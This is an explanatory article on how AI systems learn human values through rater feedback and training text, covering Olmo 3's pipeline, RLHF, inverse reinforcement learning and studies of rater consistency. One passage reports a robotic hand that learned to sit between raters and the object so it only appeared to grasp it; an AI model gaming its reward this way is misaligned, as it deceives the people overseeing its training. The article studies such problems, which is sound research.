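# How AI systems learn what people value, from human answers and from human text, and how safe each route is

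## The two routes by which AI systems learn about human values

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Nobody has managed to write down what people want as a set of rules, so developers have their systems learn it from data, by two routes. The first is to show people an AI system's outputs and collect their choices, ratings, corrections or beliefs. This is a kind of *elicitation*, which means any procedure for getting a person's preferences, judgements or beliefs into a form a system can learn from. The second route is to train a model on huge amounts of text that people wrote for other purposes, such as news, manuals, novels and forum arguments, and let it learn whatever that text reveals about its writers. The language models behind today's chat assistants use both routes.

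The question of how far to trust either route took its present shape in 2019. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) treated alignment as a learning problem. Developers would ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of their values on the answers, and optimise an AI system to do well by that model. If people answered reliably, only technical uncertainties would remain. But people have biases and limited knowledge, and how these affect their answers depends on how the question is asked. For example, "Do you prefer A or B?" may get a worse answer than "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to test experimentally which ways of asking work, with human volunteers in the roles that AI systems would later take over. Text had only a supporting role. Because questioning people is slow and expensive, books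 and the internet could supply facts, ideally as "information about the world devoid of normative content", while human answers sorted the good patterns from the bad.

Other safety researchers were giving text a much bigger role that same year. They argued that a system that gets very good at filling gaps in human writing has to predict what people say and do, and so picks up human norms without anyone having to ask people about them. If asked how people would be likely to cure Alzheimer's disease, it should describe the kind of cure people have in mind, whereas a planner that knew nothing about people might satisfy the wording of the request in a way nobody would accept. Sceptics answered that such a system continues a text as people would have continued it, so it learns to be untrustworthy wherever human writing is untrustworthy. A system can also predict norms without acting on them, and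 much of the later research concerns this problem.

### One model from start to finish

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the training data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions. The version discussed here is Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

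*Pre-training* is the first and largest stage. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one) and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict each next token. Olmo 3's pre-training mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents and about 7% from computer code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04%.

Nearly all the people who wrote the text used in this stage are unaware of their part in it, and developers decide which text to use and how much of it. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after removing spam, adult sites, duplicates and everything not in English. A small classifier then scored each page for quality. Its examples of good text included forum answers that explain things in simple terms and logs of real conversations with chatbots. The team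 threw out low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. To set the balance of topics, it trained many tiny models on different mixes and kept the mix that did best on test questions, which sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software. These steps were meant to make the model competent, but they also make some kinds of writer count for far more than others in whatever the model learns about people.

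*Midtraining* comes next and uses a smaller amount of selected text. For Olmo 3 this was 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the size of the pre-training mix. About 58% of it came from sources that the team labels synthetic. For one of these, another company's model rewrote Reddit posts and comments as multiple-choice questions, so Olmo was trained on a model's version of what people wrote. The midtraining mix also contains worked examples of following instructions and of step-by-step reasoning. After a short further phase on long documents, the *base model* is complete. It can continue almost any text, including text about AI systems. The text about AI systems in its training data may affect how the model behaves later, when it has to act as one.

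*Post-training* covers everything after that, and for Olmo 3 Think it has three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates about 2.25 million example responses. Some of the prompts came from real users (roughly 76,000 from a single collection of chatbot conversations), but other AI models wrote the responses. The team filtered out responses for problems such as incomplete reasoning and excessive repetition. The last rule on its list removes responses with "Chinese political values reflected in reasoning chains", so the data cleaning also included a decision about values.

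The second part is preference tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of responses, one marked as better. In all 200,000 pairs, the "better" response came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the "worse" one from a much smaller model in the same family, so no person marked them. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model tries out responses to about 105,000 prompts and training makes those that score well more likely. Programs check mathematics, code and whether the response follows explicit instructions, and a Qwen model scores open-ended conversation from 0 to 1.

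Olmo 3 Think has no human rater at the stage where the usual account of language models includes one. Staff did ask candidate versions informal "vibe-test" questions before choosing among them, which is a form of human judgement. The Qwen judge's standards must also come from people originally, but its makers have not released its pre-training data, so outsiders cannot find out which people.

This order of stages is still in use. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on another fully open model, lists the same sequence. But the stages are becoming less distinct. The Olmo team saved worked examples for the stages after pre-training, whereas Zyphra's *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes long reasoning traces in every phase of pre-training and midtraining. In the midtraining phases, these traces made up most of the mix.

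Olmo uses no raters, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still pays workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to the Claude Opus 4.8 documentation as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms. Anthropic also uses a written statement of principles, "Claude's constitution", which it wrote itself. It says that post-training for Claude Opus 4.7 aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in that document.

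### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to train a language model on human answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that an actor's behaviour shows its goals, and credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising the modern version. RLHF has three steps.

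The first step is to collect comparisons. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person, called a *rater*, picks the better one. Casper and colleagues write this feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where y depends on the human H, the responses x and random noise ε. They also make explicit the assumption that H has desires consistent with a single reward function.

Second, fit a *reward model*, a separate model that gives each response a score r and thereby predicts which responses raters will prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

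P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A 73 times in 100. Training starts from the raters' choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. The standard penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one.

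The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether either response is any good. A 73% preference for A may come from raters who all lean mildly towards A, or from 73 raters who are sure of A and 27 who are just as sure of B. The reward model assigns the same score gap in both cases.

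Third, train against the reward model. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards whatever scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. No person reads most of these responses. Developers often go round the whole loop several times, collecting fresh comparisons on the improved model. (Olmo 3's preference tuning uses a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model from the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model.)

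### Preferences, judgements and priors

A rater's choice may reflect a preference, a judgement or a prior. Suppose a café customer would rather have soup than salad. That is a *preference*, and no fact about the recipe can refute it. It is distinct from what she tells the waiter, since she may order the salad because her friend did. If she thinks the soup contains no nuts, that is a *judgement*, and the kitchen can prove her wrong. A *prior* is what a person believes, and how strongly, before seeing the evidence at hand. For example, she may be fairly sure before tasting anything that café soup will be too salty, and one spoonful ought to change her mind.

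RLHF combines all of these in a single click. Someone who picks response A may like its tone, may be persuaded by a false claim in it, or may have already believed that claim. The same person may also pick B next week. Irving and Askell anticipated this mixture. They observed that if a system learns to say "better" things, the better statements would include both "rain falls from clouds" and "many people dislike rain".

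*Cognitive Science*, the research agenda on this problem from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, grew directly out of their paper. It lists ways raters can introduce systematic error into training, including idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and moral blind spots. It also covers how to arrange the rating process so that fallible people still push a model in the right direction, including whether a confident rater should count for more than a hesitant one, and whether it helps to pool several raters, let them talk first, or give them more time or an AI assistant. The agenda assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do, which is already a realistic worry when the task is writing software.

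It also assumes that the quality of each output is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it yet. That is reasonable for judgements, such as whether code runs, but much less so for preferences. Irving and Askell expected people and cultures to go on disagreeing about what is good even after unlimited reflection. They thought an aligned system should recognise such cases and either do something acceptable to all sides or hand the decision back to people. A better rating procedure can remove mistakes, but it can't settle disagreements that don't come from mistakes.

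### What "safe" means here

The word needs a working definition that fits both routes. A way of learning about human values is safe, in the sense used from here on, to the extent that it passes three tests:

1. The answer (or the text) reflects what developers take it to reflect.
2. It still does so when developers optimise a system against it.
3. Collecting it, or learning from it, does no harm of its own.

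Human answers can be unreliable evidence of what people value. Casper and colleagues point out that raters are often paid per item, which encourages them to cut corners. Some knowledge workers now pass such work to a chatbot, in which case the recorded preference is another model's output. With text, the risk is drawing conclusions that are too broad. A collection of English web pages weighted towards science and software is evidence about the people who write such pages, which is too narrow a group to represent human values in general.

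Optimisation is a separate hazard because it can spoil a signal that was sound when people gave it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the raters and the object, where they could not tell that it wasn't reaching for it. An image of a hand on an object is fair evidence of a grasp until training rewards the appearance of one. Learning from text carries the same risk. When Ettinger and colleagues used a Qwen model to score open-ended conversation, they were optimising Olmo against standards that another model had learned in part from text.

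The third test concerns harms to the people who supply the data. Rating can be emotionally taxing, and Casper and colleagues note that deployed models have revealed private information. In a passage that ConductAtlas quotes, Anthropic commits to using only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards, but this policy is not evidence of what workers experience. For people whose writing is used as training data, the main risk is to their privacy. The Olmo team removed 4.9% of its collected PDF documents when screening for personal information. It asked whether a document of that type was meant for the public, so it would keep a conference paper with its authors' names and employers but remove a bank statement with the same details.

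## Inferring what people want from what they choose

The formula that turns raters' choices into scores relies on a theory of how people choose, as does every method of learning values from choices. Suppose Maya takes the stairs every morning although her building has a lift. She may enjoy the exercise, fear lifts, wrongly believe that this one is broken, or never have thought about it. A helpful assistant would act differently in each case, but Maya's behaviour is the same in all of them, so the assistant can't infer what she wants without assuming something about how she chooses.

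Machine-learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. The system observes behaviour and tries to infer the *reward function* behind it, a function that gives a number to each action or outcome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well.

### The Boltzmann model of choice

The most common assumption is that people tend to pick the better option and slip more often when the options are close. The Boltzmann model turns this into a formula in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward):

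P(choice) = exp(β × reward of that choice) / (sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a very high β almost always picks the best option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Now suppose Maya picks tea over coffee 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, and under the formula their natural logarithm, about 1.1, equals β times the gap in reward. The gap is therefore about 1.1 if β is 1, but about 2.2 if β is 0.5. A mild preference that she acts on carefully and a strong one that she acts on carelessly both produce 75%, and observing more of her choices between tea and coffee would only measure that percentage more precisely. This matters when developers pool several people's choices. If they assume the same β for everyone, a careless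 rater with strong preferences looks like someone with weak ones.

Inferring which option a person prefers is safer than inferring how strongly they prefer it. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong β still correctly ranks all the possible ways of behaving, provided the rest of the model is right.

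The formula also has a principled justification. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) consider a person whose choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. If an observer knows nothing else about the person, the Boltzmann model is the guess that adds the least further information. But observers often know more, because many human mistakes follow a pattern.

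*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (July 2026) shows that a consistent bias in raters' choices can hide which response is better. It models the log-odds of a choice as attention × reward gap + default, where the default is a pull towards one option that has nothing to do with its merits. Suppose again that raters choose response A 75% of the time, so the log-odds are 1.1. With full attention (a multiplier of 1) and no default, A is better by 1.1. If the default is 1.1, the responses are equally good. If the default is 2.1, A is worse by 1, but raters still usually pick it, perhaps because it is longer. The paper proves that for any set of rewards, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly, so more comparisons or a larger reward model cannot fix the problem. Even without defaults, uneven attention means that the choices show only which response is better, not by how much. To estimate the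 defaults, developers need evidence beyond the choices themselves. For example, swapping the order of the two responses would expose a habit of clicking on the first one.

### Opposite preferences behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how much an observer could learn about what a person wants without assuming anything about how people choose. They suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They describe the person as a reward function R and a *planner*, which is whatever turns R into behaviour, biases included. The observer has to recover both.

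We can't infer what a person wants from their choices alone, because every reward function is consistent with those choices. For any reward function, there is a planner (a rule for turning reward functions into actions) that produces exactly the person's actions, whatever the reward function is.

Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a reward paired with a decision rule by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and found that this does not help. A fully rational agent with reward R always takes the action with the highest R. A fully anti-rational agent with reward −R always takes the action with the lowest −R, which is the same action. The two agents therefore behave identically in every situation, and describing the second takes only two extra minus signs. If Maya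 always orders tea, perhaps she loves tea and chooses well, or perhaps she hates it and chooses as badly as possible. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would bring her coffee. Reversing both signs in a realistic description of a person with ordinary human biases also leaves the behavior unchanged and barely lengthens the description.

The simplest descriptions are useless in another way. In one, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for each action they take and 0 for any other. In another, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. A realistic description is longer because it must specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full description of a shopper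 would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

That last step is a conjecture. The argument for it is that people disagree, across cultures and even with their own earlier opinions, about which decisions are rational. The minus-sign argument does not need the conjecture. The result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could rig a language to give the true description the shortest program, but only if they already knew that description.

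The ambiguity becomes more serious when the observer can also influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. The sales figures would also fit the explanation that the advertisements pushed people into acting against their preferences.

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. A very weak one, that people do better than chance at getting what they want, is enough to rule out the anti-rational Maya. In the Boltzmann model, this means that β is positive.

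Harder cases remain, such as their example of a poker player, Alice. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and believe, from the odds, that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he does. These goals are exact opposites, yet calling is rational in both cases given what she believes. It would help to see her play a hand knowing Bob's cards, but only with further assumptions, such as that she wants the same thing in both hands.

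Alice's choice is hard to interpret because it depends on both her beliefs and her preferences, so an observer who is unsure of one is unsure of the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers can more easily infer a player's beliefs when they can treat the reward as known, as with a player who is serving and gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

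Observers could instead try to learn people's biases from data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports mixed results from earlier work. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. But Chan and colleagues (2021) found that an observer who knows what kind of irrationality a person has can learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. The problem is therefore not knowing which biases a person has, rather than the biases themselves.

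### Demonstrations, corrections and untrodden carpets

Another response to the ambiguity is to collect several kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues showed that many kinds fit into one framework, *reward-rational choice*. For each thing a person does, the system needs a list of what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour. It can then apply the Boltzmann formula to every kind of evidence. In their example, a robot crossing a room with a rug in it has to learn how much the person cares about keeping off the rug, keeping it clean, and getting to the other side.

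In a **comparison**, the person sees two paths and picks one. If they pick a path that goes around the rug over one that crosses it, the robot learns something about the rug but nothing about the value of reaching the other side, because both paths get there.

In a **demonstration**, the person shows the robot what to do. They choose from all the paths they could have shown, including those that never reach the other side, so one demonstration can carry more information than one comparison. But the robot has to guess which paths were available. If the person went the long way round because a chair blocked the short way, a robot that doesn't account for the chair will infer that the person dislikes the short way.

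A **correction** happens when someone pushes a moving robot off its course. The alternatives are all the other pushes the person could have given. The robot calculates how its whole path would look if it bent smoothly through the new position, and assumes the person prefers that path to the original.

**Switching the robot off** is, in this framework, a choice between two options. The person chooses the robot's path so far followed by standing still, over letting it carry on. Say stopping is worth 0 and β is 1. If carrying on is worth −3, the formula gives a 95% chance that the person presses the switch, and if carrying on is worth +3, the chance is about 5%. If the robot thought these two cases equally likely beforehand, then once someone presses the switch it should put the odds at about 20 to 1 that carrying on is worth −3. Not pressing the switch is also evidence, but only if someone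 was watching.

The framework also helps when the literal meaning of evidence is misleading. A robot told to keep out of the water could obey by never moving, but it can infer that the person doesn't want this, because they would have told it to stay still if they did. Studies that Jeon and colleagues cite found that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it did relative to what they expected, so a punishment may mean only that the robot did worse than expected.

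People also leave evidence of what they want unintentionally. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah and colleagues pointed out that a robot usually arrives in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. Somebody must have been taking care not to walk on the carpet, so the robot should probably keep off it too, even though it has never seen anyone cross the room. For each possible reward function, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the past behaviour that would have left the room as it is. A spotless carpet is very unlikely under a reward function in which people don't mind walking on it.

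The method depends heavily on what the robot assumes about the past. If the carpet was laid yesterday, its condition is very little evidence of what people want. Rooms also contain unwanted dust that nobody has removed, and a robot that overestimates how much effort people make will wrongly conclude that they want it there. Text that people wrote for their own reasons is also a trace of past choices, and inferring values from it takes similar assumptions about why people write.

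Since every kind of evidence goes through the same formula, a system can combine them by multiplying the probabilities, as long as each item is independent of the others once the reward is fixed. Jeon and colleagues found that, in the environments they tested, demonstrations were the most useful evidence at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. They also suggest treating a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give as evidence. For example, if someone reaches for the off switch instead of giving the robot a gentle push, that suggests a push would not have been enough.

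Combining evidence greatly narrows the range of possible rewards, but only within the assumptions of the framework. If we reverse the signs of the reward and β for every kind of evidence, all the probabilities stay the same, so Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational person fits the combined evidence as well as the rational one does. One secure assumption can be enough to fix the sign of the reward. For example, if we are sure that people switch robots off to prevent bad outcomes and not good ones, we can infer the sign from that and then check whether people's other choices imply the same one.

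### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Every model of human choice will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors some standard models can tolerate. A model that assumes people always act optimally can tolerate none. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best way to behave if the real person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best one most often, whatever the pattern of their other mistakes. This condition allows for a lot of human error, but not for a bias strong enough to make the wrong action the usual one, such as a habit of putting off medical appointments.

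Both models fail if the observer is wrong about the discount rate (how much a reward counts when it comes one step later) or about what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate had only asked whether the inferred reward would be exactly right, and had assumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results.

In the same year, Hong and colleagues found grounds for optimism. They first proved that tiny errors in the model can produce huge errors in the inferred reward, but the proof relied on a contrived person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the observer sees. They also proved that under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average mismatch between the model and the person. Roughly, the condition holds if making an option more rewarding never makes people turn away from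 it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. They found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition. Still, small mismatches did not cause large errors in their experiments with small grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, which used simulated biases and one derived from real players.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to the case they had left open. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, 1 means that the rankings are reversed, and about 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated. If the assumed discount rate is off by any amount, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5.

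An example with money shows why. Suppose someone values £1 at the next step at 90p now, a rate of 0.90. Getting £900 now and paying £1,000 at the next step makes no difference to them. At a rate of 0.91, the later payment is equivalent to £910 now, so the same deal loses £10. Now take any reward function and add this deal to one of two routes. A person with a rate of 0.90 behaves the same with or without the deal, so an observer sees identical data in both cases and must give the same answer. But at a rate of 0.91 the deal can reverse which route is better, so that answer is badly wrong in at least one case. The same problem arises at a rate of 0.901, because a deal ten times as large also loses £10.

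Errors about the effects of actions do similar damage. Suppose someone on a slippery floor tries to step right and is equally likely to move right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Under both, trying to step right earns 1 on average, so the person's behaviour can't show which reward function they have. On a dry floor, where people go exactly where they step, the first function rewards stepping right and the second penalises it.

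Their third result is about errors in observing behaviour. Someone who very slightly prefers tea and someone who very slightly prefers coffee will order almost the same drinks, so a small sampling error can reverse the conclusion about which drink a person prefers. Ruling out small reward functions, where little is at stake, does not remove the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that make no difference to any choice.

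This is a worst-case analysis, so one awkward pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Real people's preferences may not contain enormous sums that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the bad results, but whoever restricts it has to be sure that the true reward is still in the set. They also object that Hong and colleagues assumed a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide, and measured error in a way that can make opposite preferences look close together. Hong and colleagues had themselves called the first assumption strong. The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other. Small errors in the model can lead to small errors in the inferred reward, but only under assumptions about what people could want and how their choices depend on it, and those assumptions can't come from the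 choices alone.

Most of the later work has confirmed the limits. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically remove either the ambiguity or the modelling errors entirely, except possibly in very narrow domains. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) both explain that even a perfect model of choice leaves some ambiguity about what people want, because the limit on Bradley-Terry scores, which capture only differences between options, also applies to sequences of actions.

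According to the August 2026 paper on dynamic discrete choice, a model with a wrong discount rate can fit people's behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. The paper also finds that certain predictions about how people would act in changed circumstances hold even when the rewards remain uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise derives guarantees about an agent's behaviour in some new conditions when the observer does not know how the agent believes the world works. So an observer can sometimes predict what people will do without knowing what they want. That is enough for some forecasts, but not for building a system meant to pursue what people want in situations they have never faced.

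The theorems about discount rates matter less for RLHF than for robots that learn by watching people. A rater comparing two finished responses is not planning a sequence of steps, so there is no discount rate to get wrong. The attention result does apply, because a standard reward model treats every rater as equally reliable on every pair and does not account for defaults. It also assumes that raters can see what they are judging, which is false if they see only part of the outcome.

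## Whether raters' answers express stable preferences

RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning both infer people's preferences from their choices, which only works if those people had preferences. Survey researchers and psychologists have known for decades that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. AI researchers have recently begun testing whether the people who rate chatbots do the same.

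### Findings from surveys and psychology

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) brings together three older findings relevant to whether raters' answers express stable preferences.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared how the same people answered the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many people seemed to be answering at random. They had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*. Surveys that offer "I don't know" get very different results from those that don't.

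The second finding is that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Paul Slovic described this in 1995 as the construction of preference, and the best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971. Many people chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the large one. No single reward function fits both answers, because they rank the gambles differently. The answers still contain some information. Choosing the safer gamble shows that a person cares about winning, and putting a higher price on the other shows that they care about the size of the prize. The wording of the question determines which of these affects the answer more.

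Raters may also understand the same word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may want advice they can act on. Their average score then mixes answers to three different questions. If raters disagree because they have different values, a system could adapt to each of them, but if they disagree because they understood the instructions differently, developers should rewrite the instructions.

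Findings about opinion polls and gambles may not apply to RLHF, where a rater usually compares two concrete responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many of these comparisons probably do reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. They expect stable preferences to be less common when raters judge harm, political neutrality or emotional support, because many people have never had to form a view on how a chatbot should handle these.

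### How to test an answer

One answer can't show whether there was a preference behind it. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose asking again under conditions that shouldn't matter, and counting how often the answer stays the same. For scores out of 100, they suggest treating two scores as consistent if they are within about 15 points of each other:

consistency = (repeated items with scores at most 15 points apart) / (all repeated items)

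A rater who sees 20 items twice and gives close scores on 14 has a consistency of 0.7. When raters choose between two options, only an identical choice counts as consistent, and someone who chose at random would get about 0.5.

The same calculation works for several kinds of test. Asking an identical question later can expose non-attitudes. Rewording the question without changing its meaning can expose constructed preferences, and reversing the order of two responses can expose raters who click without reading. Developers can also check whether a rater's answers to several questions about the same value are coherent. None of these tests can detect that raters understand a word differently, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will still answer consistently. To detect such differences, developers have to compare patterns of answers between groups or ask raters what they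 thought the question meant.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four kinds: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, *measurement artefacts* (where the rater misunderstood the task) and genuine preferences. A genuine preference can still be unsettled, as when someone cares about an issue but hasn't made up their mind.

### Asking the same person twice

To see how common these problems are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing data for people who had scored nearly the same thing more than once. One of their sources was PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people talked to language models and scored the responses. It contained 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

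That percentage is uncertain. An appendix to the paper reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, and does not explain the difference. These pairs may have been matched by question but not by response, in which case we would expect different scores. Even among the 136 pairs, only 65 had the same response both times.

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The gaps between scores ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. The researchers classified each case by hand, considering the topic of the exchange, the quality of the response, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

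| Kind of answer | Cases | Example of one person's scores for the same exchange | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question | Fix the task or screen raters |
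| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | Train on it |

The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers selected because the scores were far apart, not a share of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say their method cannot estimate what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

The classification also depends heavily on their judgement about which topics people can have preferences on. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 unstable scores for greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. They did the same with 7 of the 8 unstable scores for factual questions, but with none of the other 18, which include the four about ethics or politics. The paper is mainly concerned with questions of value, but all its evidence for missing preferences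 comes from pleasantries and factual questions. Its few unstable scores on questions of value look more like they came from people who cared about several things and weighed them differently each time.

Raters also look less consistent when they give scores than they would in ordinary RLHF. A person who thinks a greeting is fine may not care where they put the slider, and a reward model trained on comparisons never uses the slider's position. Having people repeat a comparison would be a better test.

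*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of whether raters repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". They could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes were from a preference to none. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their models only on the strong ones. The sample is very small, but these participants had more reason than most raters to have an opinion, because the responses answered their own questions.

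Other raters have been much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated some pairs of responses again after a substantial delay and in the opposite order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. They were rating the responses' form and meaning, which may be easier to judge consistently than which response they would rather receive. So stability probably varies a lot with the task, and a figure from one dataset is a poor guide to another.

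### Asking the same thing in different words

The second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with child trafficking. A language model wrote the prompts at different levels of severity, and the final selection deliberately favoured borderline cases.

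No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They found seven, and judged that three of them made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

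In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, such as a more graphic description of children abusing a cat. Raters scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 8% of cases.

These results are harder to interpret than exact repeats, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Some of the inconsistency may also come from ignorance, a possibility Ghafouri and colleagues raise when they discuss raters who lack technical knowledge. A rater who doesn't know what boron does has to rely on alarming words to judge whether a reactor plan is dangerous. That rater may still have a stable preference for avoiding nuclear accidents, but needs information or an expert's help to apply it.

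### What happens to the majority verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent raters change the overall result. According to their abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points.

The body of the paper instead describes the 13.2 points as the difference in harm scores between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher scores, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

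The 18.6% figure should also be read with care. To get their verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to their appendix, using only consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only inconsistent raters changed it on 11 prompts. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. Verdicts on borderline prompts are also the most easily reversed, so a dataset full of such prompts will show more reversals than ordinary training data would.

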